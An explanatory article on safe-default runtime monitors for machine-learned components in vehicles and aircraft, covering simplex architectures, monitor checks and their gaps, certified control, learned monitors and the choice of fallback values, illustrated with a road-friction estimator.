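# Safe-default monitors for AI components, and how far they lower the assurance the AI needs

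## What is a safe-default monitor, and what problem does it solve?

A safe-default monitor is a small piece of conventional software, containing no machine learning, that sits between a machine-learned component and the rest of a system. The learned component includes the software that runs the learned model. The monitor checks each of the component's outputs while the system runs. It passes on acceptable outputs unchanged and replaces any other output with a safe default, a value that engineers chose beforehand because the rest of the system can act on it without danger. Engineers can examine a short piece of ordinary code far more thoroughly than they can examine a neural network, so the hope is that high trust in the monitor makes up for limited trust in the learned component.

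A car might use a learned component to estimate the road's grip from camera images and wheel-speed readings. The component outputs a friction coefficient between 0 (no grip) and 1 (very good grip), which a conventional program uses to set the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. An estimate that is too low mostly makes the trip slower, but one that is too high can cause a collision, because braking distance depends on friction. On a level road, it is roughly the square of the speed divided by twice the product of friction and gravitational acceleration. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car needs about 40 metres to brake to a stop if friction is 0.8 and about 160 metres if it is 0.2. If the component reports 0.8 when the true value is 0.2, the program therefore leaves far too little room. A safe-default monitor would replace the report with a low value if its check detected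 the error. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) discuss nearly the same arrangement in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, where a worst-case value overrides an input such as a friction estimate whenever the input's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

### Why learned components resist assurance

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a component does what safety requires of it. Safety standards define assurance levels, which set how much assurance is needed. In civil aviation the levels run from E up to A, and A places the strictest requirements on the development process. Other industries have their own scales. According to Fenn and colleagues, a safety-related function in aviation has both a limit on how often it may fail per hour of operation and an assurance level, which addresses design mistakes. A component that performs the function alone, with nothing to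 catch its errors, must meet both requirements in full. Fenn and colleagues think a learned component working alone might be acceptable where the safety requirements are minimal, but is unlikely to be acceptable where they are moderate or higher.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can read a learned component's requirements. For conventional safety software, engineers write the requirements down, break them into smaller ones and trace each to the code that meets it. For a learned component, the training data replace the written requirements. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, points out in SCSC-153B, its guidance on autonomous systems, that the data encode the requirements only implicitly, as the desired relation between inputs and outputs, so developers and other stakeholders can't review them directly. For example, no engineer writes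 a rule for wet leaves on cobblestones. The data set may include some labelled pictures of them or none, and the network's response depends on whatever pattern it learned in training. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries, likewise notes that data determine what a learned algorithm does, whereas instructions determine what a classical one does. It lists "specifiability" among the seven main challenges of certifying such systems.

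Learned components are also wrong more often. If every incorrect output counts as a failure, the Safety Critical Systems Club expects even the best of them to have an error density orders of magnitude above that of traditional safety-critical software. This is the judgement of experienced engineers, not a measurement, and it counts harmless errors, such as estimating a road's friction as 0.48 when it is 0.50. But even rare serious errors can recur quickly when outputs are frequent. A component that produces ten outputs a second and makes a serious error once in ten thousand will make one about every seventeen minutes.

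A high failure rate is harder to manage when engineers can't determine what it is. In 2023 Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components, and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance. They mention that one group claimed in 2020 to have determined such rates for a safety-critical aviation application, but had withheld the essential explanation of its method from the public.

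Demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing alone takes a long time. After *n* hours of testing without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To claim fewer than one failure in a million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of driving without a failure, on roads and in weather that match what the car will later meet. The same arithmetic holds for conventional software, but there engineers can also use reviewed requirements and code traced to them as evidence, which a training set does not provide.

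Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) argue in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that it is typically unreasonable to expect learned models to be as reliable as traditional components, so the system around a model has to tolerate an occasional wrong output. To do that, it must detect that the output is wrong and replace it with something that lets the rest of the system carry on.

### Missing values, wrong values and safe states

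Some kinds of failure are harder to tolerate than others. Safety engineers distinguish loss of function, where a component delivers no output, from erroneous function, where it delivers the wrong output. If the camera's power supply fails and no friction estimate arrives, the driving program can detect that it is missing. If the component reports 0.8 on ice, the program can't detect the error from the value alone. Fenn and colleagues observe that loss is usually easier to detect than erroneous function in conventional systems, and expect the same of systems with learned parts. A correct estimate is also of little help if it arrives after the car has reached the ice.

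A safe-default monitor converts erroneous function into something close to loss of function. Once it has rejected the 0.8, the car has only a cautious assumption about the friction, not an estimate. This exchange is worthwhile if the system can do without the function for a while, as a car can by driving slowly, but not if the loss is itself dangerous. A flight controller that fell back on a single constant command might lose the aircraft, so the designer needs a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted and can take over the job for a time. Fenn and colleagues point out that any monitor that can only disconnect a faulty component, or flag its output as invalid, rests on the assumption that losing the function matters less than getting it wrong.

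A safe default is only a value passed between two programs. It differs from a safe state, which is a condition of the whole system in which the risk of harm is acceptably low, such as a vehicle stopped off the road. Sending a friction of 0.2 leads the driving program to slow the car but does not stop it, and slowing down helps if there is still time and room for it.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) divides the states of a physical system into operational states, in which it does its work, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states, which are neither. The safety margin is the shortest distance from the operational states to the mishap states. For someone walking near a cliff, it is the distance to the edge. When the states are discrete, it is the number of hazardous steps in between,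 as in the paper's example of a child-proof medicine bottle, whose cap has to pass through a pushed-down position before it opens. A monitor has to act while some of that margin is left.

### From interlocks to the simplex architecture

Engineers put simple, trusted devices around complicated ones long before machine learning. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not heat with its door open, even if its timer malfunctions. Sha and colleagues cite the circuit breaker, which cuts a current that has grown too large, and the anti-lock brake, which starts pumping when the wheels skid. Both devices act when the system crosses the boundary of its operational states. Chemical plants also separate safety from regular control. Process Engineering's *SAFE CONTROL of critical systems*, a trade article written while the functional-safety standard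 IEC 61508 was still a draft, states that any plant above the lowest hazard grade requires an independent safety system alongside the regular process controller.

Later writers on machine learning mostly build on a version of the idea called the simplex architecture, which was originally designed to make upgrades safe. Sha and colleagues, working at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describe a factory whose research department had worked out a better production process. The factory never installed it, because the last change to the control code had brought the process down at a cost of thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want another change. The standard remedy, running the same program on several computers and following the majority, could not help. An upgrade has no effect, however good it is, unless engineers install it on a majority of the computers, and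 then a bug in the new program makes the whole system fail.

The proposed solution was analytic redundancy, in which two components need not give identical results as long as both satisfy the requirements that matter. An aircraft's oxygen masks are analytically redundant to its pressurised cabin because they keep the passengers alive, though they are a poor substitute for it. A simplex system lets new, complicated software control the plant as long as the plant stays within safe limits, and hands control to a simple safety controller when it does not. The paper describes a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it, in which audiences were invited to put bugs into the control software while it ran. It reports that their changes could improve the control but not degrade it. The paper gives no measurements, so this is little more than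 a proof of concept.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the design to a semiconductor process that deposits thin films from a plasma. Histories of the field often begin with that paper, as *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) does, but the 1995 report already had both the name and the design.

In 2001 Sha gave the argument a more general form in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo's slides of the same title, which cover Sha's article, set out the model behind it. The reliability of a program over a time *t* is R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is its logical complexity (roughly, how many cases someone must check to verify it), E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant. If a team instead splits that effort equally among three versions, each has reliability R³. A majority vote among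 them then has reliability 3R⁶ − 2R⁹, provided they fail independently. For R = 0.90 that is about 0.82, which is lower than the 0.90 the team would get by writing one program. Foo concludes that the single version is nearly always more reliable.

By the same formula, though, voting does better once R exceeds about 0.96, and safety-critical software should be well above that. The stronger objection to voting is therefore the other one in the slides, that there is no method for ensuring that faults in different versions are independent. Lowering the complexity C avoids this problem, and halving it raises R as much as doubling the effort does. This is the argument for a small trusted core.

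Sorting a list shows how such a core works. The critical requirement is that the result be in order, while speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers can prove a slow method (bubble sort) correct but not a fast one (quicksort). They can run the fast method and pass its result to the slow one. If the result is already in order, the slow method confirms this in a single pass. Otherwise, the slow method puts it in order, and the only drawback is the extra time. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes simplex as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to Foo, Sha had already put neural networks on the untrusted side as an example of a technique that is hard to verify.

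Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for designs in which trusted monitors and fallbacks limit the behaviour of a less trusted function during operation. ASTM, a standards organisation, published a runtime assurance standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017. In the second edition, which was still in preparation when Nagarajan and colleagues described it, a safety monitor watches for misbehaviour, a switch changes the source of the commands, and a recovery function (a fallback controller) keeps the larger system in a safe state.

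### Three architectures for tolerating wrong outputs

The Safety Critical Systems Club outlines three system designs that tolerate incorrect outputs from a learned component. In the design that looks simplest, a validity checker written as conventional software makes the component try again when it rejects an output. The component can re-run on the same input if its behaviour is partly random. If it is deterministic, the system must first adjust the input, because the same input would produce the same wrong answer. The checker is hard to design because it must catch incorrect outputs without rejecting many correct ones. Ashmore and colleagues list that balance as an open research challenge.

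Another arrangement, taken from avionics, runs several learned components in parallel and combines their outputs by a vote or some other rule. The designer then doesn't have to define what a valid output looks like. But independence is again a problem, because three friction estimators that learned from the same pictures may well fail together on the same unfamiliar surface, and the vote would then accept their error. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that machine learning may make separate channels easier to produce than in traditional software, but doubts whether designers can make the channels different enough when they share large amounts of training data.

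The remaining design has two different channels, a learned component that performs well but may produce unsafe outputs and a conventional program that always behaves safely but may perform very poorly. A safety switch, built much like the validity checker, selects which channel's output the rest of the system receives. This is the simplex idea, with the learned component in place of the risky upgrade.

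A safe-default monitor is the simplest form of this two-channel design, in which the conventional channel is just a stored value or a very simple rule. According to Ashmore and colleagues, when the switch rejects an output, the system can substitute the output of a conventionally developed program, a fixed "safe" value, or the model's last good output. Whether the last good output is still safe a few seconds later depends on the system. Unlike the re-run, substitution does not depend on the learned component getting a second attempt right, and it does not need a second model whose errors must differ from those of the first.

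The Safety Critical Systems Club writes that, in this two-channel design, the conventional channel and the switch may be able to provide much of the assurance, which would reduce the level of assurance the learned model needs. The Club adds that its objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use". In the car, the trusted part would be only a check, a switch and one stored number. The network that estimates friction could then be wrong more often than a safety engineer would otherwise accept, provided that the check catches enough of the dangerously high estimates.

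## What can a simple monitor check, and what does it miss?

The number of dangerously high friction estimates a monitor catches depends on what it can compare them with. It needs only a clock to detect a late estimate. To detect that an estimate of 0.8 is wrong, it needs evidence about the road, and the more of that evidence it has to interpret, the less simple it becomes. Coverage and false alarms describe how well the monitor performs. Coverage is the share of the learned component's dangerous outputs that the monitor rejects, and a false alarm is the rejection of an acceptable output.

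Fenn and colleagues describe a list of guidewords that engineers use to identify the ways software can contribute to an accident. An output may never arrive (omission), arrive when none was required (commission), arrive early or late, or have the wrong value. A monitor can test for most of these without any information about the road, but not for a wrong value that looks plausible.

### From a clock to the operating domain

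To detect a missing or late estimate, a monitor needs a clock and the time the camera took the picture. The camera should supply that time, because a learned component that has frozen might otherwise keep sending its last estimate with a new timestamp.

A range check compares the estimate with fixed limits. It rejects a friction of 1.7, a negative friction or a result that is not a number. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of template safety arguments for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, expect developers to know the permitted ranges of most system variables, so gross errors should be detectable. However, many networks end in a function that can only produce numbers between 0 and 1. For these networks, the range check catches faults in the surrounding software but none of the network's own mistakes. Fenn and colleagues think simple range checking may be necessary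 for a learned component but may not be enough to establish that its output is safe.

To check the rate of change, the monitor has to remember a few earlier estimates. Friction can fall suddenly when a car drives onto ice, but an estimate that jumps between 0.2 and 0.8 several times a second is probably wrong. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose combining a check on the present output with one on the recent past, to catch oscillations, and one that extends the current trend, to catch an output about to leave its limits. They report results only for the checks on the present output.

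A steady friction estimate of 0.8 on ice passes all of these checks, because they use only the component's own output. An independent sensor adds outside evidence. In the simplest case it measures the same thing, as when a monitor compares distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and a stereo camera. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example of what a developer might plausibly claim with current technology: that a check against satellite positioning removes 80 per cent of false traffic-light detections. Few cars have a second friction sensor, so the monitor in the example uses a thermometer instead. A thermometer can't measure grip, but a reading near freezing is a reason to doubt a high friction estimate.

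The most demanding of the simple checks is whether the input falls within the learned component's operating domain, the range of conditions for which its developers designed and tested it. A friction network trained on daylight pictures will still produce a number at night, and that number may look normal. Kaakai and Raffi built such checks for a Renault plant, where a learned classifier judges from photographs whether a weld is compliant. The classifier's performance fell sharply when pictures were too dark, too bright or too blurred. Kaakai and Raffi used artificially altered pictures to find the limits, and wrote rules that raise an alarm when a picture falls outside them.

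LNE, a French testing and certification body, independently evaluated the rules on 11,000 images. The rules flagged 99 per cent of the pictures that were too dark, nearly all that were too bright, 96 per cent of those with horizontal motion blur and 90 per cent of those with vertical motion blur. Between 21 and 32 per cent of the alarms were false, depending on the type of defect. That proportion would probably be higher in a factory where nearly every picture is good, because there would be fewer bad pictures to flag. The detection rates are impressive for such simple rules, but they measure how often the rules recognised a degraded picture, not how often they caught a wrong verdict on a weld. The classifier can also misjudge a sharp, well-lit picture, and these rules would not flag it.

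### A monitor for the friction estimate

Put together, the five checks make a very short program. The thresholds below are illustrative, and 0.2 is the safe default.

```
every 0.1 seconds:
    e = latest friction estimate
    t = outside thermometer, in degrees Celsius

    if e is missing, or its picture is over 0.3 s old:
        send 0.2
    else if e is not a number between 0 and 1:
        send 0.2
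    else if e is more than 0.3 above the lowest valid
            estimate of the last second:
        send 0.2
    else if t is missing, or (t < 3 and e > 0.5):
        send 0.2
    else if the picture is too dark, too bright or too blurred:
        send 0.2
    else:
        send e
```

The third rule restricts only increases, because the dangerous errors are overestimates. When the estimate jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the monitor sends the default for a second, then accepts the higher value if it has persisted. The rule has to compare the new estimate with the component's earlier estimates, not with the values the monitor sent. Otherwise, after one substitution, the monitor would compare every later 0.8 with the 0.2 it had sent and never accept the higher value.

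The thermometer rule applies below 3 degrees because a road surface can be colder than the air above it. It treats a missing reading as a failed check, so a broken wire can't disable the rule unnoticed. On a cold, dry day, the monitor rejects an estimate of 0.8 even though it may be correct. With a friction of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the car has to drive at half the speed to keep the same braking distance.

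### Guards and the feasibility test

Bloomfield and colleagues divide a monitor into three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the learned component is known to perform badly. For example, a photocell can detect that the light is too poor for flying a drone. A health guard checks the component's internal state for problems such as unusual patterns of activity in the network or heavy use of computing resources. A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with limits on what the component should do. In the friction monitor, the rule about picture quality is an environment guard, and the range, rise and thermometer rules are behaviour guards. The program has no real health guard, although a late estimate can be a sign that the computer is overloaded.

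Bloomfield and colleagues describe a health guard called attribution-based confidence. It makes many small changes to the input, mostly to the features that most influence the output, and counts how often the component still gives the same answer. An answer that changes easily deserves less trust. But a network can give the same wrong answer to a group of similar, unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers advise using this guard only alongside others.

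They also say that before building any monitor, a designer must establish that some region of operation is both safe and effective. Engineers must be able to describe that region in terms they can assure more easily, and to a greater extent, than the learned component. The monitor must also be able to detect when the system leaves the region, in a way that lets a recovery function act.

The friction example shows how hard it is to find a rule that is safe, useful and easy to assure. The rule "never pass an estimate above 0.2" is trivial to assure and fairly safe, but it makes the learned component pointless. "Never pass an estimate above the true friction" would be safe and useful, but applying it requires knowing the true friction, which the component is there to estimate. "Never pass an estimate above 0.5 near freezing" is easy to assure and leaves the component useful in warm weather,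 but it is only partly safe. Behaviour guards on learned components commonly face this difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues think such guards may be less applicable the closer they are to the learned algorithm, because its outputs are less predictable and a small change in the input can have a large effect.

### What gets past the checks

Suppose the car drives onto wet leaves on a mild autumn day. The true friction drops to 0.3, but the component still outputs 0.8. The monitor accepts this estimate because it arrives on time, is within range and is steady, the thermometer reads 12 degrees, and the image is sharp.

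Errors also get through on the days the thermometer rule is meant for. An estimate of 0.5 on ice passes because it is not above the limit. If the true friction is 0.2, a car at 90 km/h needs about 160 metres to brake, but the driving program allows only about 64. The rule reduces the size of the possible error without removing it. A limit of 0.3 would reduce it further but cause more false alarms. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a related gap. When a tiny change in the input makes a component's output swing widely, the output is often wrong, but the monitor may not react if all the values stay inside the permitted region.

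Errors can also be caused deliberately. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that a learned model makes a confident mistake. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of black lines painted on a road that a model takes for lane markings. They think such inputs are likely to fool generic monitors and recommend specific defences. An attacker who knew the friction monitor's rules could aim for a steady estimate of 0.5 on ice, or 0.8 on wet leaves, which the monitor would accept, rather than 1.7, which it would not. But altering the camera's input doesn't change the temperature, so near freezing the attacker can't get an estimate above 0.5 past the monitor. This is a good reason to include at least one check that uses a physically different measurement.

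That protection disappears if the monitor and the component depend on the same sensor. Suppose engineers replace the thermometer rule with one based on wheel slip, and measure the slip with the wheel-speed sensors that the learned component already uses. A sensor fault that hides slipping would both raise the friction estimate and prevent the rule from rejecting it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event makes both the component and the monitor fail. It can make the risk reduction much smaller than their separate failure rates would suggest. Bloomfield and colleagues give a shared input stream as an example, and Kaakai and Raffi list avoiding such failures among the design principles of Confiance.ai, a French industrial research programme.

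Separate sensors reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, since fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner at once. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) therefore advise engineers to consider how far failures coincide, using experimental data where possible.

### Why a check on perception tends to become perception

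In the simplex architecture, the complicated part was the controller, and ordinary sensors measured the state of the plant, such as the angle of the inverted pendulum. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues observe that in an autonomous car, interpreting the sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than controlling the car. In a standard simplex design, the safety controller relies on an interpretation made outside it, so if the perception system misses a pedestrian, neither controller will brake for them.

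Ferreira and colleagues show the limits of simple rules by comparing a mobile factory robot with a car's emergency braking system. To keep the robot from colliding with a person, its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to whatever a laser detects, and stop the robot if anything is too close. The car may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle, so stopping for every object would be far too cautious. A simple laser reading doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. A camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but no simple rule about pixel brightness can extract it. A monitor that recognises pedestrians therefore needs a pedestrian detector, which in practice means another neural network.

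Chow and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They want a monitor to be verifiable, meaning small enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. It should be honest, intervening only when the proposed action would be a safety risk, and it should be sound, preventing accidents across a wide range of typical conditions. They conclude that a conventional monitor for an autonomous car can have any two of these properties but not all three:

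- Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple and seldom intervenes without need, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it isn't sound.
- Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances, can be honest and sound, but it relies on the car's full perception system and so isn't verifiable.
- A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sound, and not at all honest.

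In snow, for example, a laser scanner reports many points close to the car even on an empty road, because snowflakes reflect its light. If the monitor brakes only when more than 10 per cent of the points are close, it may miss a motorcycle that fills less of the view. If the threshold is much lower, snowfall will set it off. To avoid both errors, the monitor would have to filter out snow without filtering out motorcycles, which adds the complexity it was meant to avoid.

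This argument rests on cases and is not a proof. It applies to tasks where the danger is visible only after interpretation, which excludes the factory robot. It also concerns what a monitor needs to ensure safety by itself. Chow and colleagues accept that monitors lacking one of the properties are still useful. The thermometer rule would prevent some accidents but miss others, so it can't be the whole safety argument for the friction estimate.

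### Making the controller supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues' answer is certified control, in which the main controller does the difficult perception work and the monitor only checks evidence. As in the sorting example, checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. With each action it proposes, the controller sends a certificate containing the action, a selection of sensor readings that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation of those readings. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but can't forge them. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

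To show that the road ahead is clear, the controller selects laser reflections from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each reflection is evidence that nothing blocks the line between the scanner and the point it came from. The monitor checks that these points span the width and height of the lane, include every scan row within it, and leave no horizontal gap wider than a set limit. The controller may use any method to discard reflections from snow. If it discards reflections from a real obstacle by mistake, the evidence will have a gap and the certificate will fail.

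The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, using falling confetti to simulate snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear behind the confetti. The team then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles, using plastic cables to represent fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller had 2,231, including library code, even though the controller used no machine learning. One setting of the gap limit rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour. That is enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle, and a stricter limit would require more points and more time to check them.

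Lane markings were harder to check. The certificate contains a camera picture and the proposed lane lines, and the monitor tests whether the lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and aligned with markings in the picture. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, it caught several lane-detection failures. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which Chow and colleagues consider too slow for a production car, though within a factor of ten of the speed needed. The monitor also rejected certificates when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. The researchers accept that this certificate is less trustworthy than the laser one, because a lane line is a social convention and not a physical obstacle.

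They then addressed a known type of accident, in which a car mistakes a band of sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line. They added laser points to the certificate, and the monitor checked that the supposed line lay on the ground. It correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. However, the certificate contained no proof of where the ground was, so the controller's calculation of it had to be trusted too, which put part of the perception problem back into the trusted part of the system. That calculation was too complex to verify easily and worked poorly on steep or uneven roads.

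These were demonstrations on staged scenes and recorded drives, without error rates, but they support the central claim that checking can be much simpler than finding. The method works best where the evidence has a direct physical meaning. It suits road friction poorly, because a picture of a road is not physical proof of its grip. A controller could offer signed measurements of how the wheels responded to a brief touch of the brakes, and a small program could check them, but they would cover only the road under the car, not the road ahead. Certified control also depends on trusting the sensors, so a signed reading from a faulty sensor still counts as evidence. It doesn't suit a single network that turns camera pictures directly into steering commands, because Chow and colleagues assume a controller whose design a logical safety argument can justify.

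### Checking predictions against the world

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) focuses on the system's internal model of its surroundings rather than on single outputs. Perception builds and maintains the model, and the system uses it to plan and act. Much of the safety argument then concerns whether the model stays accurate as the world changes. To test that, the system uses the model to predict its next sensor readings and compares the prediction with the actual readings. The paper calls a large prediction error a surprise. If the surprise comes from a mistake in sensing or interpretation, the system should mask the mistake or recover from it. If it comes from a real change, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, the system must revise the model.

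The 2021 templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a way to tell these causes apart. If only one sensor, or one related group such as all the front-facing cameras, disagrees with the prediction, the fault is probably in that sensor or group, and the system can rely on the others. If many sensors disagree, the world has probably changed. They calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time. They warn that, as with any vote, the gain disappears if all the sensors fail on the same unfamiliar object.

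The main weakness of the approach is that a systematic misperception may produce no surprise. *Model-Centered Assurance* acknowledges that its safety argument has to guard against such errors, according to *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022), which builds on the same idea. In the friction example, a car whose model puts friction at 0.8 predicts almost no wheel slip under moderate braking, so heavy slip on ice would expose the error. But a car travelling straight ahead at constant speed barely slips whether or not the road is icy, so its predictions hold and the error goes undetected until the car has to brake for the one in front. The 2022 paper argues that a system should also respond to ambiguity and novelty, but detecting novelty usually takes machine learning.

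Prediction can catch errors that a range check would pass, since a wrong value inside the permitted range may still conflict with readings from the other sensors. But a program that maintains a model of the whole traffic scene is not a small monitor. Bloomfield and colleagues note that it may contain its own learned components, for instance to predict where other vehicles will go.

### Learned monitors

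The remaining option is to train a monitor to recognise unfamiliar or misleading inputs, accepting that this takes machine learning. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal mechanisms, in which the model learns to estimate how reliable its output is, from external monitors, which examine the model's inputs, internal activity or outputs. One external monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and then rebuild them. It rebuilds pictures like those in its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture is a warning. Ferreira and colleagues think such methods are more likely than traditional image checks to detect familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training pictures were taken in summer.

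However, an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. A friction network may handle a new kind of asphalt well and misjudge a road that closely resembles its training pictures. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs. They write that a monitor would, in principle, need only an accurate measure of the model's uncertainty, but the methods that provably provide one are too slow for real-time use. Their survey found conflicting experimental results and no basis for firm conclusions about which techniques work. In an earlier evaluation by Ferreira and others, several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers.

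Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a neural network to predict how reliable another network, which reads speed-limit signs, is under the current conditions. The sign reader is right 98 per cent of the time on clear pictures. The team combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur on 4,110 pictures, which made 25 sets and 102,750 pictures in total. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each set and used it to sort the sets into three classes. Above 70 per cent the car could drive normally, between 40 and 70 per cent it had to limit its speed, and below 40 per cent it had to stop or hand over control. The monitor learned to assign pictures to these classes and was right for 92 per cent of the test pictures.

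A monitor that always answered "normal" would have scored about 60 per cent, because 15 of the 25 equally large sets belonged to that class. The training and test pictures had the same artificial haze and blur, and the team divided them at random, so versions of one photograph could appear in both groups. The classes also describe conditions rather than individual outputs, so in a set where the sign reader is right 75 per cent of the time, the correct answer is "normal" even though a quarter of the signs are misread. Vardal and colleagues present the work as an initial experiment and plan more realistic tests.

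*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor that forecasts danger to the whole system. It can therefore ignore a component's harmless mistakes, such as when a car takes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. In one of the paper's two simulated cases, an aircraft taxiing along a runway must stay within five metres of the centreline, and a learned component estimates its distance from the line. The monitor receives the component's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent deviations and the operating conditions. It forecasts the coming deviations as a range of probabilities and bases its warnings on the pessimistic end of that range. Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models in experiments that took more than 7,500 GPU hours, and found the method effective. The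 Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations, with acceptable delay and use of resources. But all four models are deep neural networks, so the same questions about requirements and failure rates apply to the monitor as to the component it supervises.

Newer and larger models have changed the proposals but done less to solve this problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, would use foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to turn sensor data into an explicit description of the objects in a scene, their relations and the constraints that apply to them. Conventional software could then check simple rules against that description, such as a minimum distance to a pedestrian. The agenda notes that the link between physical observations and these symbols is often incomplete in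 open environments, and warns against treating the description as unquestionable truth. Even a rule simple enough to prove correct can't protect a pedestrian whom the description leaves out.

Bloomfield and colleagues kept machine learning out of the guards in their 2021 example because a guard needs more assurance than the component it checks, and a learned guard may be impossible to verify. Engineers can still run a learned monitor next to a simple one and send the safe default whenever either rejects an output. The learned monitor then can't let through anything the simple one would stop, although its extra false alarms may do harm if the default is unsafe at that moment. This arrangement could well catch the wet leaves, but until engineers can assure the learned monitor, they can't count on its extra coverage when they argue that the friction network needs less assurance.

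## What replaces a rejected output, and when is the replacement safe?

The friction monitor sends 0.2 whenever a check fails, and whether that is safe depends on how slippery a road can get. Based on published measurements, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, assumed a friction of 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.64 on wet asphalt, 0.41 on snow or wet leaves, and 0.14 on glaze ice or water deep enough to lift the tyres off the road. They set the lower limit for any road at 0.1.

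The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is friction and g is gravitational acceleration. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a car needs about 46 metres if μ is 0.7, 228 metres if it is 0.14 and 319 metres if it is 0.1. A car that assumes 0.2 allows only about 160 metres, which is nearly 70 metres too little on glaze ice with a μ of 0.14. A default of 0.1 would allow enough distance on the ice, but a car that assumes it has to slow to about 34 km/h to plan a stop within the 46 metres that were enough on a good road.

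### What the monitor can send

The Safety Critical Systems Club lists four ways to respond when a subsystem that supplies the learned component's inputs, such as a camera, fails. The system can reuse the last good input, substitute a constant "good" or "safe" input, derive an input from another subsystem, or declare the component's output incorrect. Each response has a counterpart for rejected outputs, though the counterparts work slightly differently.

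Holding the last accepted output can prolong an error, because an output can pass the monitor's checks and still be wrong. If the component had been reporting a friction of 0.7 on ice before the picture blurred, the monitor would hold that wrong value. When a camera breaks, by contrast, its self-test may show when the fault began, so the reading before that was probably good. Even a correct value soon goes out of date. At 25 metres per second, a vehicle travels 12.5 metres during a half-second hold, which is enough to get from dry asphalt onto a frozen bridge, and 125 metres during a five-second hold. A short hold makes sense when a single estimate is missing, but the time limit has to run from when the camera took the picture behind the held value. If each hold restarted the clock, the monitor could hold an old value indefinitely.

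A constant works better as a replacement for an output than for an input. If the system replaces a missing picture with a plain grey one, the network will still produce a friction estimate, which engineers can't easily predict. A constant output goes straight to a conventional program, whose response they can work out in advance. A worst-case value is a constant set at the most dangerous level the quantity can reach, and the 0.2 was not set at that level.

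A value from another subsystem can be less pessimistic. For example, a small table could give a cautious friction value for each combination of temperature and rain. The table must not share the learned component's weaknesses, and if it is very good, the learned component might be unnecessary. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which a lookup table takes over wherever the neural networks are known to perform poorly. In principle, a table good enough for that role could do the whole job, but the system uses networks because they need much less memory and power.

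Declaring an output incorrect means sending a flag that marks it as invalid. The flag doesn't specify how to respond, so every program that uses the value needs its own tested response.

When no single value would work as a replacement, as in controlling an aircraft, the monitor switches to a fallback controller. According to Fenn and colleagues, whether this controller must perform as well as the learned component or can just "limp home" depends on the context and on how often it will be used. A controller that is acceptable for one minute a month may not be acceptable if it has to take over every rainy evening.

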